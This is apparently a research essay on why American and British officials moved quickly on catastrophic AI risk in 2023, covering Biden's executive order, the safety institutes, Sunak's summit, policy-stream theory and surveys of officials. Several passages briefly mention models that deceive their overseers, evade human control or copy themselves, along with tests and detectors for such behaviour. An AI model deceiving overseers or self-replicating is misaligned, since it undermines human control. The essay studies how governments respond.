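In the order's opening statement of purpose, Biden warns of fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. He does not mention mass deaths or loss of control there, although the order later discusses models that deceive the people overseeing them.

The best count, Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023), divided the order into 150 requirements for government bodies. Of these, 23, or 15 percent, concerned safety standards and testing, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. That slightly overstates the share concerned with catastrophic risk, since it includes items such as a Treasury report on how banks should handle AI-related hacking. The share is higher when measured by length, because the section on safety and security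 fills a little under a quarter of the order's pages, but part of that section deals with matters such as labelling AI-generated images.

Besides the reporting duty, the measures closest to catastrophe included these:

- The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and to recommend rules.
- The Department of Energy had to develop tests for whether a model's answers could contribute to nuclear, biological or chemical threats.
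- Agencies that fund research in the life sciences had to make their grant recipients buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.
- Commerce had to consult the public about powerful models whose weights anyone can download, and advise the president on what to do about them.

The DNA rule may have been the most practical of these. It would make it harder to produce a pathogen, whether or not an AI model had helped design it. But the rule applied through research grants, so it did not bind private buyers without federal funding.

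The remaining 85 percent covered a wide range of topics, including visas for foreign experts, support for workers, discrimination in housing and courts, consumer protection, privacy, and the government's own use of AI. The largest topic was recruiting AI experts into the federal government, with 21 requirements, almost as many as all the catastrophe-related topics combined. Agencies need such experts to make much use of the test results they receive from companies.

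Counting requirements also understates how much the catastrophic part mattered. The reporting duty covers only a few of the 150 lines, but it directly bound AI developers, while most of the other lines required agencies to write guidance, study a problem or hire people. The safety section was also the most urgent. Stanford found that 90 percent of its requirements had deadlines, compared with half of the requirements on workers and half of those on privacy.

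### What the president could not do alone

An executive order directs the government, and it can compel anyone else only where Congress has already passed a law allowing it. The Defense Production Act let Biden demand information, but no existing law let him set up an AI licensing system like the one Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed in September, or give people a new right to sue a developer.

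The president could not provide new funding through the order, so it told the Department of Energy to carry out its plan for testing tools only as far as "available appropriations" allowed. Regulators that Congress has made independent of the president remained free to make their own decisions, and the order only "encouraged" them to consider requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to follow AI safety guidance.

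The order's most serious limit was that a later president could revoke it. The Congressional Research Service noted in *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023) that Congress could turn parts of it into law. The White House seems to have understood the danger, since nearly all of the order's deadlines fell within a year. Stanford's researchers suggested that officials might be trying to finish before an election could bring in a president who would undo their work. Congress did not write the reporting duty into law before Trump revoked the order. In June 2026 he signed his own order, which included a monitoring requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement in Executive Order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026).

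### The American institute

Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. As part of NIST, it would help develop standards for testing models and give researchers places to study new risks. She named its leaders the following February and, a day later, launched a consortium of companies and other organisations to support its work.

In March 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute, less than a tenth of the £100 million that Britain had given its taskforce. The money paid for some government capacity, but Congress had passed no rules for the institute to enforce.

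The institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Each company agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, and to work with it on ways to measure and reduce the risks. The announcement did not include the other five companies that had made promises at the White House in July 2023.

These agreements were voluntary, as was the access that British testers had. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a different part of the Commerce Department, could require companies to report the results of their own tests, but not to give access to their models. The institute could therefore examine a new model only if the developer let it. Within a few months OpenAI had allowed this for o1 and Anthropic for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the American and British institutes tested both models jointly.

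## Why did officials move so fast?

Governments probably acted in 2023 rather than five years earlier because of the new language models. The models are a weaker explanation for why some ministers began to talk about extinction, since nothing ChatGPT did that winter looked like a threat to humanity. Officials got that idea mostly from scientists and company heads, and each government's domestic politics then shaped what it did.

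### Kingdon's three streams

The idea of a policy window comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who studied how the US federal government decides what to work on. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe the model in his 1984 book as three streams of activity that run largely apart from one another:

- Problems: the many issues that compete for officials' attention.
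- Proposals: ideas that people inside and outside government work on, sometimes for years before anyone wants them.
- Politics: elections, public mood and pressure from organised groups, which give officials a motive to act or to leave a subject alone.

Occasionally a window opens in which someone can join Kingdon's three streams of problems, policies and politics, and it usually closes soon afterwards. Kingdon called the people who spend their time and energy joining them "policy entrepreneurs".

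In this model, advocates develop solutions before officials turn to the problem, the reverse of the order most people expect. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, explains that officials' attention shifts quickly, while a workable proposal for a major change may take years or decades to develop. Once the window opens it is, in Kingdon's words, "too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Advocates therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Their proposals also have to be acceptable, and it takes time for enough people to get used to a new idea.

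Governments in 2023 mostly reused what they already had. Britain modelled its taskforce on its vaccine unit and its scientific report on the climate panel's work, and Biden used a 1950 law to demand reports. Licensing needed a new statute and probably a new agency, and it was not enacted, although Altman, Bengio and two senators all wanted it. The people who moved fastest also had the fewest others to persuade. A prime minister or a president could act with a small staff, whereas a Senate bill needed dozens of votes.

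Cairney adds that officials often respond to an ill-defined problem with a vague solution, which is a fair description of "early or priority access".

A weakness of the model is that almost any decision can be described afterward as a meeting of three streams. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge that critics have accused the model's users of failing to define and measure their terms consistently. The model is more useful for sorting explanations than for proving one of them. The table sorts six explanations and gives a rough test for each.

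| Explanation | Stream | What one would expect if it were the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Direct experience of the new models | Problems | Several governments act soon after the models appear, and officials talk about what they saw the models do |
| Warnings from scientists and company heads | Problems | Officials repeat the warnings and act shortly after hearing them |
| Regret over social media | Politics | Officials were already hurrying to regulate AI before ChatGPT |
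| Prestige and elections | Politics | Governments prefer visible events to quiet work |
| Rivalry between London and Washington | Politics | Each government copies or pre-empts the other |
| Advisers who already held the concern | Proposals | Detailed measures appear quickly, and they deal with catastrophe |

### What alarmed Biden

The fullest account of Biden's motives comes from Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the work on the executive order. Reed told the Associated Press that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*). Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had seen AI write bad poetry. He had also heard voice cloning, which Reed called "incredible and terrifying" because it could turn three seconds of someone's speech into a whole fake conversation.

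These demonstrations influenced the order. According to Boak and O'Brien, the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labelling AI-generated content. He also worried that scammers might imitate a relative's voice on the phone to take money from older people. Kilander (2023), in *Biden’s AI concerns were fuelled by a Mission*, reported that Biden told the audience at the signing that he had watched a fake of himself and asked, "When the hell did I say that?"

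Reed also told the AP that he and President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. In the film's opening minutes, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. "If he hadn't already been concerned" before the film, Reed said, Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". The anecdote was popular with newspapers. Hagy and Jones (2023) put it in their headline, *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order*, though they concede that it is unclear when Biden saw the film and that the order was months in the making.

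The anecdote is very weak evidence of why officials moved fast. The film opened on 12 July. By then Biden had already met technology critics in San Francisco, where he told them to take as long as they needed, and his staff had been negotiating with AI companies since May. The promises those companies published on 21 July covered models that could copy themselves, so the White House was considering the idea of an uncontrolled AI by the time the film opened or within days of it. Reed said only that the film added to an existing worry, and an aide talking to reporters as the president signs an order has good reason to tell an appealing story.

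In Kingdon's model, a personal experience or a powerful symbol can draw attention to a problem, but the effect soon fades without firmer evidence, according to *Towards understanding the drivers of policy change*, a study of tuberculosis policy in South Africa.

The rest of Reed's list, which includes neither engineered disease nor loss of control, is more informative than the film. After seeing what the models could do, Biden was worried mainly about fraud and fakery. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed, describes a cabinet meeting that summer at which members tried ChatGPT and one asked it to make a bioweapon, which it could not do. Reed said the White House did worry about homemade biological weapons, but "we're just as worried about what scammers can do". About 15 percent of the order's requirements dealt with potentially catastrophic dangers, which is roughly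 what one would expect from people who thought this way.

### Regret over social media

Biden believed that the government had dealt with social media too late and that young Americans' mental health had suffered for it. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled him saying that with AI "we can't move at a normal government pace".

Reed felt this more strongly than most. Early in 2023 he invited Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, to the White House with two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit Reed had helped to set up. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* reports that Harris described social media as society's first battle with AI, and said "we lost". Harris's group also warned that the new tools would soon be able to find holes in computer code instantly. Reed said the meeting strengthened his belief that AI would shake the foundations of American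 life, though the threat he expected to have to guard against was its effect on "our ability to tell what's real and what's not".

Regret can't have been the trigger, because Reed had felt it for years without treating AI as urgent. He was working on technology policy for a children's media group by 2018, and in 2020 he co-wrote an essay attacking the legal immunity of online platforms. But when he listed technology problems for a colleague early in Biden's term, he put AI last.

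Regret over social media is a better explanation of the pace once the White House had begun, and it also helps to explain why the White House took the lead. A federal privacy bill failed in 2022, which, according to the profile, cemented the view that Congress could not keep up with the internet and so made the president's own powers look more attractive. The hearings showed that the same regret gave Blumenthal and Hawley a reason to work together in the Senate. But social media had taught all these officials to fear manipulation, fraud and corporate power, not a machine that might resist being switched off.

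### What Sunak stood to gain

In a June speech quoted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), Sunak said he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, even though he did not want to regulate.

Critics thought Sunak had political reasons to move fast. Britain had struggled for influence since leaving the European Union, the Conservatives were deeply unpopular, and he had to face an election by January 2025. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), many researchers and campaigners also saw his position as a way to court technology companies while the economy was weak. OpenAI and Anthropic had both opened London offices within the previous year. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, told GZERO Media (2023) that Sunak needed the summit "to project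 success at home".

The Institute for Government, a London think tank, argued that people should take Sunak at his word, because a summit on AI was unlikely to win many votes. It accepted that he might want a legacy and a distraction from duller problems, and thought this could explain why he rushed to hold a summit before settling Britain's own rules. The argument about votes is persuasive, but it is less persuasive as a reason to rule out prestige, because a prime minister can enjoy appearing beside Kamala Harris and Elon Musk without expecting any electoral benefit.

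Prestige does not explain the shift well, because Sunak's government had wanted it all along. In April, when the taskforce was mainly about productivity and public services, ministers already hoped to make Britain a "global standard bearer" for safety. That ambition stayed the same between April and June while the focus moved towards catastrophe, so something else must have caused the change. Prestige also doesn't easily explain why the institute did most of its testing in confidence.

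Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told reporters that Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7 group of rich democracies, which was writing a code of conduct for AI developers. On this account, Britain took up catastrophic risk partly because nobody else had claimed the subject. Britain could not match American industry or the size of the European market, but it could be first to take up this subject. White was speaking on the eve of the summit, when any official would want the choice to look deliberate. Still, the motive he gave is unusually frank, and it is hard to see why he would have invented it.

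Rivalry with Washington explains less of the speed. Biden signed his order two days before the summit, and his commerce secretary announced the American institute on the summit's first day. GZERO Media thought the order took some attention away from Sunak. The Institute for Government noted a debate about whether the Americans had upstaged the British, and cited a *Financial Times* headline reporting a denial that they had.

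The summit may well have determined the week in which Washington made its announcements. Congress did not fund the American institute until the following March, which suggests that Washington announced it before the preparations were finished. But the two governments do not seem to have been racing each other on catastrophic risk. The order followed months of meetings, and Sunak had presented the summit in June alongside Biden, with whom he had agreed to work on AI safety. According to ITPro Today, Harris's office helped to get civil society leaders invited to Bletchley, and Harris used her own speech in London to talk about harms that AI was already causing.

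### Did Sunak ask about a statement nobody had published?

Sunak's explanation was that experts had warned him. "The very pioneers of AI are warning us," he said at London Tech Week on 12 June, in a passage that TIME quotes, and he mentioned "the most extreme risks of all". The extinction statement had come out two weeks earlier, so he could easily have been responding to it.

The meeting on 24 May is harder to explain. According to TIME, Sunak asked the three company heads about the extinction statement six days before it was published. He probably did not mean the March pause letter, because it did not compare AI to pandemics or nuclear war and it asked the three men's companies to stop work.

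According to its press release, the Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact, and it named all three company heads when it released the statement. It must have collected at least some signatures beforehand, and the three may have signed by 24 May. In that case a signatory, an adviser or the center itself could have told Downing Street about the statement before its release. But no public record gives the dates they signed or shows that anybody told Sunak.

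The other possibility is that TIME's sources misremembered. TIME published its account in January 2025, twenty months after the meeting, relying on two unnamed people. By then everyone involved knew the statement well and could easily have mistakenly placed it in an earlier conversation. However, the magazine correctly dates the taskforce's start to a month before the meeting and Sunak's speech to about three weeks after. The joint text that the UK government published on the day of the meeting doesn't settle the matter, because it mentions "existential threats" but no declaration.

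The simpler explanation is that Sunak had advance notice of the statement, though this remains a guess. The statement's public launch cannot have started his interest, because the joint text shows him discussing existential threats with the company heads six days earlier. Either he had privately seen or heard of a draft, or he had picked up the concern somewhere else. Dragoş Tudorache, who was helping to steer the European Union's AI law through its parliament, told reporters that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after the March letter, and that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". Tudorache was defending a rival approach and had no inside knowledge of Downing Street. His date is plausible, but a month after the letter, ministers launched a taskforce devoted mostly to economic growth.

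### Models or advocates?

Barnett argued that the timing "strongly suggests" that impressive language models, rather than any special push from effective altruists, prompted officials to act. His view is consistent with officials having done little about much the same warnings between 2016 and 2018, and with several institutions moving at nearly the same time in 2023. Ulnicane's *Governance fix* also traces major controversies over how to govern generative AI to ChatGPT's launch, and examines the first international responses, from the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Bletchley summit. All these governments saw ChatGPT within the same few months, so it can account for the G7's response, which Sunak's poll ratings cannot.

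In the comments under the post, some readers disagreed with Barnett. Ulrik Horn suggested that policy was moving partly because effective altruists had funded the right institutions, and pointed to a ranking that placed two of them above Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, on AI. The ranking is weak evidence because, as Siebe Rozendal noted, it drew on a huge mixed sample of think tanks, journalists, donors and policymakers, and several obscure institutes also did well in it. But Rozendal agreed with Horn's general point and made a better case for it, arguing that years of earlier work had made the risk credible and identified specific issues to work on, which made it easy for established scientists such as Bengio and Hinton to read the arguments and speak openly.

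Timing cannot settle this disagreement, because officials would have moved in the spring and summer of 2023 whether they were reacting to the models directly or to people the models had alarmed. The advocates spoke up as soon as the models appeared, and the pause letter came about a week after GPT-4.

The subjects officials worried about are better evidence of why they acted than the timing of their worries. The American and British governments had access to the same chatbots but listened to different people. The White House was under pressure from labour and civil rights groups, and met the American Civil Liberties Union among others. In October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, it had also published a blueprint for an "AI Bill of Rights", which covered problems such as algorithms that unfairly deny people credit. Its later order was mostly about those subjects, along with the fakes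 that Biden had seen for himself. Sunak questioned the heads of three AI laboratories about extreme risks, then hired researchers who had worried about catastrophe for years. The institute that resulted tested models for deception and self-copying. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, also finds that ideas mattered in Britain, which changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to talk of a threat to humanity.

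Two governments are a small sample, and White's point about the vacant niche would explain some of the difference between them. The American order is still a useful check, because the part on catastrophic risk includes help with weapons of mass destruction and evasion of human control in its definition of a dangerous model. Nobody would learn about those risks from an hour with ChatGPT, so someone must have brought them to officials' attention.

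Advisers who already worried about catastrophic risk explain part of the speed, but most of them came too early or too late to have set it. Hogarth arrived in June, after Sunak had changed his mind. Whoever put "non-aligned" AI into Britain's 2021 strategy had to wait nearly two years for a prime minister to take it up. In Kingdon's terms, they had at least the beginnings of a proposal but no policy window. Nitarshan Rajkumar's timing fits best, since he joined the technology department in April, but there is no evidence that he was the person who alarmed Sunak.

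Barnett is therefore probably right that the models drew officials' attention, but the models did not determine which risks officials focused on. Advocates had the same difficulty in 2026, after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post urging more advocacy, says the model opened "a brief window of attention" but complains that policymakers are "still worried about the wrong risks".

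## Were officials already receptive before ChatGPT?

Before ChatGPT, many American officials were willing to regulate AI, and a few states had passed laws on uses such as facial recognition and automated job interviews. It is much less clear that officials would have taken the risk of catastrophe seriously, because hardly anyone had asked them about it. How quickly governments moved in 2023 doesn't settle the question, since they could have moved fast whether or not officials were receptive before ChatGPT.

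### The argument from speed

Latent receptiveness is a willingness to take the risk seriously that officials already had before anything prompted them to show it. Anyone who infers it from the speed of 2023 has to argue in four steps:

1. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, several governments took up the risk of AI catastrophe.
2. Governments form new convictions slowly, and a year is too short for one to form from nothing.
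3. The officials who acted must therefore have been willing to take the risk seriously beforehand.
4. Since they were willing beforehand, they would have responded to anyone who explained the risk to them earlier.

The rival explanation is that events in 2023 made officials receptive. On that view, an official who would have dismissed the idea of AI catastrophe in 2018 changed their mind after trying ChatGPT or hearing famous scientists warn of extinction.

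Governments only partly took up catastrophic AI risk within a year of ChatGPT's release. The US Senate passed no legislation on it, and most of President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with other issues. Britain went furthest, but the shift there came from a prime minister and a few advisers. Their receptiveness is weak evidence about other ministers, let alone officials in general.

The claim that convictions form slowly is weaker still. Laws take years because many people have to agree to them, but one person can change their mind in weeks. In the ten weeks between his two hearings, Senator Blumenthal came to accept that the dangers might include extinction. Even legislatures can act quickly after a large enough shock. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened government surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Law enforcement agencies had wanted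 some of those powers for years, but Congress approved them only because of the attacks.

Officials' behaviour in 2023 can't show whether argument alone would have persuaded them in 2018. By the summer of 2023, every official had access to both the arguments and ChatGPT, and some may also have needed to see a machine that could write a senator's opening statement, as ChatGPT did for Blumenthal. No such machine existed in 2018, so only officials open to argument alone would have come round then. A defender of the argument could reply that Blumenthal must have been receptive to begin with if two hearings were enough to move him, but he may have been receptive only to argument and demonstration together.

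### Sleepwalkers and fire alarms

In his post of November 2023, Matthew Barnett also reasoned from how governments had responded that year, but he drew a conclusion about the future. He rejected the "assumption of an inattentive humanity" and expected governments to make their rules stricter and broader as AI became more powerful. He gave three reasons:

- People think ahead, and they often take the advice of well-informed experts.
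- AI would improve gradually and noticeably over years, which would leave time to study each model's failures.
- Not wanting AI to kill everyone is a natural thing to care about.

People didn't want AI to kill them in 2016 either, but most of the experts the White House consulted that year thought general AI was decades away, and people outside the field had much less chance to notice its progress. Barnett's reasons therefore fit both officials' inaction in 2016 and their quick response in 2023. They require only that officials would respond once experts were worried and the technology was visibly improving, not that officials had been ready to act all along.

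To support his view, he forecast a 60 to 90 percent chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a simulation, for example, or have a separate "lie detector" model check its answers.

Barnett thought strong regulation would probably come anyway, so he worried more about bad rules than about missing ones. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. The law banned getting around the digital locks on copyrighted works, even for people who infringed no copyright, and some critics believe it has discouraged cryptography research.

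Stefan Schubert, who had written about "sleepwalk bias", objected to Marius Hobbhahn's comparison between an AI disaster and an oil spill. People understand oil spills, he argued, and one spill does not normally make them fear many more. He expected an AI disaster to alarm people far more because the technology was new, poorly understood and growing more powerful every year.

In 2023, governments reacted before any such disaster, which is more than Schubert's point required. This weakens the assumption that they would not pay attention, but it doesn't show what officials had thought beforehand. The same is true of the surprise that people in AI safety expressed at Biden's order. Peter Wildeford wrote that AI was advancing faster than expected but that the policy response was "much better than expected". Schubert replied that if people considered the response a 1-in-100 outcome, their models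 had been "seriously wrong". Their surprise is good evidence that they had underestimated governments, but they may have misjudged either officials or how a product like ChatGPT would affect them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on fire alarms was partly about scientists. He listed three things that leading researchers had said would convince them that general AI was near:

- They could see for themselves how to build it with existing tools.
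- Their own work no longer felt difficult.
- An AI impressed them with intelligence that still felt magical, as opposed to abilities they knew how to engineer.

Yudkowsky thought these signs would come too late to serve as an alarm that would let everybody act without looking foolish.

ChatGPT was not a fire alarm by that demanding standard. Experts still disagreed in front of senators in December 2023 about how close general AI was, and Sam Altman had avoided the word "extinction" at his hearing in May. But a bolder prediction that Yudkowsky made in 2013 described 2023 poorly. He suggested that as AI became more sophisticated, the same small group would go on worrying, while the rest of society would see no difference between the latest breakthrough and older ones, such as the computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess, and would carry on as before.

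Yudkowsky's pessimism also rested on how he expected general AI to arrive. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a small team developing it out of sight, "a brain in a box in a basement", until it could improve itself. In that scenario, governments fail to act because they see no sign of the project. Someone could believe this and still think officials would listen to a good argument, although Yudkowsky had little hope of that.

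One commenter on Barnett's post thought that people in AI safety had committed the fundamental attribution error, which is to explain behaviour by character when the situation explains it better. To someone who found the danger obvious in 2021, governments that did nothing looked careless or incapable. The commenter thought that officials had not understood the evidence, and that "now that they do understand, they will react accordingly".

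If the reader was right, a good briefing might have done in 2018 what ChatGPT did in 2023. The White House committee of 2016 counts against this view. Its members understood the argument about extinction but thought that general AI was a long way off. A clearer explanation of the danger would not have changed that belief. Evidence that general AI was closer might have, but in 2016 even the people who were worried had little of it.

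Another reader blamed the researchers' politics. The reader wrote that many of those around San Francisco were libertarians who expected little from government, and that many also thought AI would take off too fast for governments to matter. Barnett replied that he broadly shared the libertarian outlook but had always expected governments to regulate a frightening new technology, though not thoughtfully. A third reader asked how often such political talk leads to real action, and worried, reasonably given what happened after 2023, that governments would delay the measures, dilute them or divert them to lesser risks before moving on to the next crisis.

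### How much can speed prove?

Speed alone is weak evidence that officials were already receptive. For illustration, suppose that someone starts out thinking it equally likely that officials were already receptive and that a shock made them newly willing to act. Officials who were already receptive would probably respond fast once something prompted them, so suppose that the probability of a fast response is 0.8 in that case. But a shock strong enough to create new willingness would probably also create urgency, so the probability might be 0.6 under the second explanation. With these numbers, a fast response raises the probability that officials were already receptive from 50 percent to only about 57 percent.

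Multiplying each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance of a fast response under that hypothesis gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for latent receptiveness and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for its rival. The updated probability of latent receptiveness is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30), or 57 percent. The fast response, the most striking fact about 2023, therefore raises the estimate by seven percentage points.

If somebody had approached the same officials years earlier and failed, the same calculation would lower the probability of latent receptiveness from 57 percent to 33 percent. This assumes that a good approach would have, say, a 0.3 probability of failing if officials were already receptive and 0.8 if they were not.

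| Evidence so far | Chance of this evidence if officials were already receptive | Chance of it if events changed their minds | Probability that they were already receptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 50% |
| Fast response in 2023 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| Fast response, and a good early approach failed | 0.3 | 0.8 | 33% |
| Fast response, and a good early approach succeeded | 0.7 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Fast response, and a weak early approach failed | 0.6 | 0.8 | 50% |

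In the last three rows, the two chances refer to the early approach alone. All these numbers are invented, and other people would choose different ones. The result depends on the ratio between the two chances in a row. For speed alone to raise the probability from 50 to 90 percent, officials who were already receptive would have to be nine times as likely to respond quickly as officials whose minds had just changed, which seems implausible.

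An early approach is better evidence because the two explanations predict different outcomes, but only if it was a fair test. The worried groups that wrote to the White House in 2016 asked for so little that even receptive officials could easily have done almost nothing. If the chance of failure was 0.6 for receptive officials and 0.8 for others, the estimate returns to 50 percent, where it started.

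The calculation also treats officials as a single group that was either receptive or not, but a few legislators, such as Representative Bill Foster, were clearly more open than others. It is more useful to ask how many officials were receptive, and surveys are one way to find out.

### Local officials, before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement. It reports two surveys that asked elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships the same questions, the first in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release, and the second a year later. There were 524 complete responses in 2022 and 504 in 2023.

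| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect on the country until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| It will be negative | 35% | 55% |

These results partly support both explanations. A majority of local officials already wanted the government to regulate AI before they had heard of ChatGPT. But support rose by 18 points in a year, and Republican support reached a majority only in 2023. Support appears to have risen much more among Republicans than among Democrats, though Hatz and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant after adjusting for other factors. They also could not rule out other influences during that year.

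The survey did not measure concern about catastrophes such as extinction, loss of control or mass deaths, although its funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, also pays for work on AI catastrophe. Officials who wanted the government to regulate AI may have had other concerns in mind. The most popular policy in the survey was stricter data privacy, with 80 percent support across the two years. Seventy-two percent supported rules to make sure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair", a phrase that could apply to a hiring tool as well as to a model that helps make weapons.

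Two questions came closer. One asked about AI's overall effect until 2100, and opinion became much more pessimistic. The change is far too large to be chance in samples of this size, but an official could expect a bad century because of lost jobs or disinformation. The other asked whether AI would make a war between great powers more likely by 2050, and across both years 56 percent thought it would. Such a war could be a catastrophe on the largest scale, but governments have feared one since long before AI, and someone can believe AI makes it more likely without believing that people could lose control of AI.

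These officials became much keener on regulation in the year after ChatGPT, but their opinion on great-power war, the question nearest to catastrophe, did not change significantly. In the main analysis, their other expectations about AI's effects up to 2050, such as on surveillance and misinformation, did not change significantly either. When the researchers treated "I don't know" as a missing answer instead of a neutral one, they found that officials had become more worried about misinformation, the economy and democracy, but the result for war was still not significant.

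These officials also had little to do with what happened in Washington. The typical municipality in the survey had about 5,000 residents. Most respondents thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half felt too poorly informed to make them. The researchers warned against assuming that state or federal policymakers thought the same way. The two surveys also reached different people, so they cannot show whether any individual changed their mind.

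### An email to every state legislator

State legislators have more power over AI than town councillors. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, two political scientists tested legislators' interest in AI. Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States.

They assigned the emails at random. One group of legislators received only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website. Others received either a story or expert information with a fact sheet. Some of these messages were about economics and competition between countries, and the rest were about social and ethical problems. The stories covered the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. All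 the emails invited the legislator to a webinar about AI that December.

The journal article on the experiment, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the plain email and that expert information worked about as well, raising it by 28 percent. These are relative increases, so if 100 offices in a group had responded to the plain email, about 134 in a group of the same size would have responded to a story. Legislators of both parties responded to ethical messages as much as to economic ones. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI legislation were more likely to engage.

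This is good evidence that an outsider could get some attention for AI in 2021 at almost no cost. But engagement meant clicking on a link, or signing up for or attending the webinar. A click might take a few seconds, and an assistant might have made it. None of the messages were about catastrophe. It would have been easy to add an email about extinction to the experiment, and this would have tested much more directly whether officials were already receptive to concerns about catastrophic risk.

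Getting a legislator's attention is also much easier than changing their position. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two state legislatures, in which policy expertise from lobbyists had no detectable influence on legislators' positions. The same information did influence them when it came from a member of the legislature's own staff. An email from a think tank is more like lobbying than like advice from staff, so a legislator could have read about AI in 2021 without changing how they voted.

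### What state legislators wanted to regulate

Some of the same legislators also answered a follow-up survey, which Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff sent to 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and report in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Of the 129 who took part, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and the parties did not differ significantly. Asked to choose between two statements, 73 percent preferred the one that called AI's social and ethical risks "a major concern" to one that said they would not be too hard to address.

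Most respondents were ready to act on AI a year before ChatGPT, but they may not have been typical of state legislators. Only about 2 percent of those invited took part, and people who answer a survey on AI policy are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Respondents had also recently received the emails from the experiment, which may have affected their answers. Republicans, who tend to favor regulation less, made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

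It was also easy to support the "careful management" of AI, as 96 percent did, because this commits a legislator to very little. Only 45 percent would have supported making companies assess the risks of certain AI products. Republicans were 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support giving the government more expertise in AI, which Britain's government later got from its testing institute.

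The laws that states passed are better evidence of what legislators were willing to do. Jacobson and colleagues counted 19 AI measures that state legislatures enacted between 2019 and 2022. Most of them promoted AI, studied it or built up the state's own ability to deal with it. Six regulated it:

- Alabama and Colorado restricted how the authorities use facial recognition.
- Illinois passed two laws on companies that use AI to screen job applicants.
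- Colorado acted against unfair discrimination by insurers that use algorithms.
- Idaho opened to public inspection the tools that estimate whether a defendant can safely go free before trial.

Nothing in that list concerns catastrophe. Officials were willing to put binding rules on AI, the highest of the four levels of uptake, well before ChatGPT, but they did so to address recognized harms that already had victims. A legislator could worry about those harms without sharing the concern that MIRI had raised with the White House.

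The Idaho law, passed in 2019, also shows how agreement can depend on keeping the problem vague or uncontroversial. Its sponsor, the Republican representative Greg Chaney, first wanted companies to show that their tools were free from racial bias. A colleague denied that such bias existed, and a defence lawyers' association called the bill "a solution in search of a problem". Chaney then dropped the bias requirement and argued only that people should be able to see how the tools worked. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the new version unanimously.

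Jacobson and colleagues found a similar pattern in Illinois and Colorado. Legislators from both parties could agree that AI carried risks, but they split when a bill named a harm the parties already argued about or imposed more than a light burden. This suggests some caution about the high figures in all these surveys. A legislator who agreed in 2021 that AI needed careful management might still have objected to requiring a licence to train a large model. But extinction was not yet associated with either party, so it might have been easier to raise than racial bias.

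### What briefers heard in Congress

The surveys left out catastrophe, but a few people raised it with legislators in person and wrote down how it went. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* is one such account, a conversation between two people who use the pseudonyms Orpheus and hath. Orpheus was working on policy at the Center for AI Safety and had little political experience. In May and June 2023, Orpheus had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, mostly after writing to them without an introduction.

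Before going, Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most of those Orpheus asked had never spoken to congressional staff, and the few who had did not discuss AI risk with them. One prominent person told Orpheus not to go. Even six months after ChatGPT's release, people who worked on AI governance had hardly raised AI risk with congressional staff, which helps explain why there is so little evidence from before the release.

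Orpheus had expected ridicule but met very little. Staff were busy, knew little about AI and were grateful to anyone who would answer basic questions, such as what a large language model is. Some said they were worried about an AI like Skynet and glad that somebody was working on the problem. Many wanted to see draft legislation, which Orpheus had not brought.

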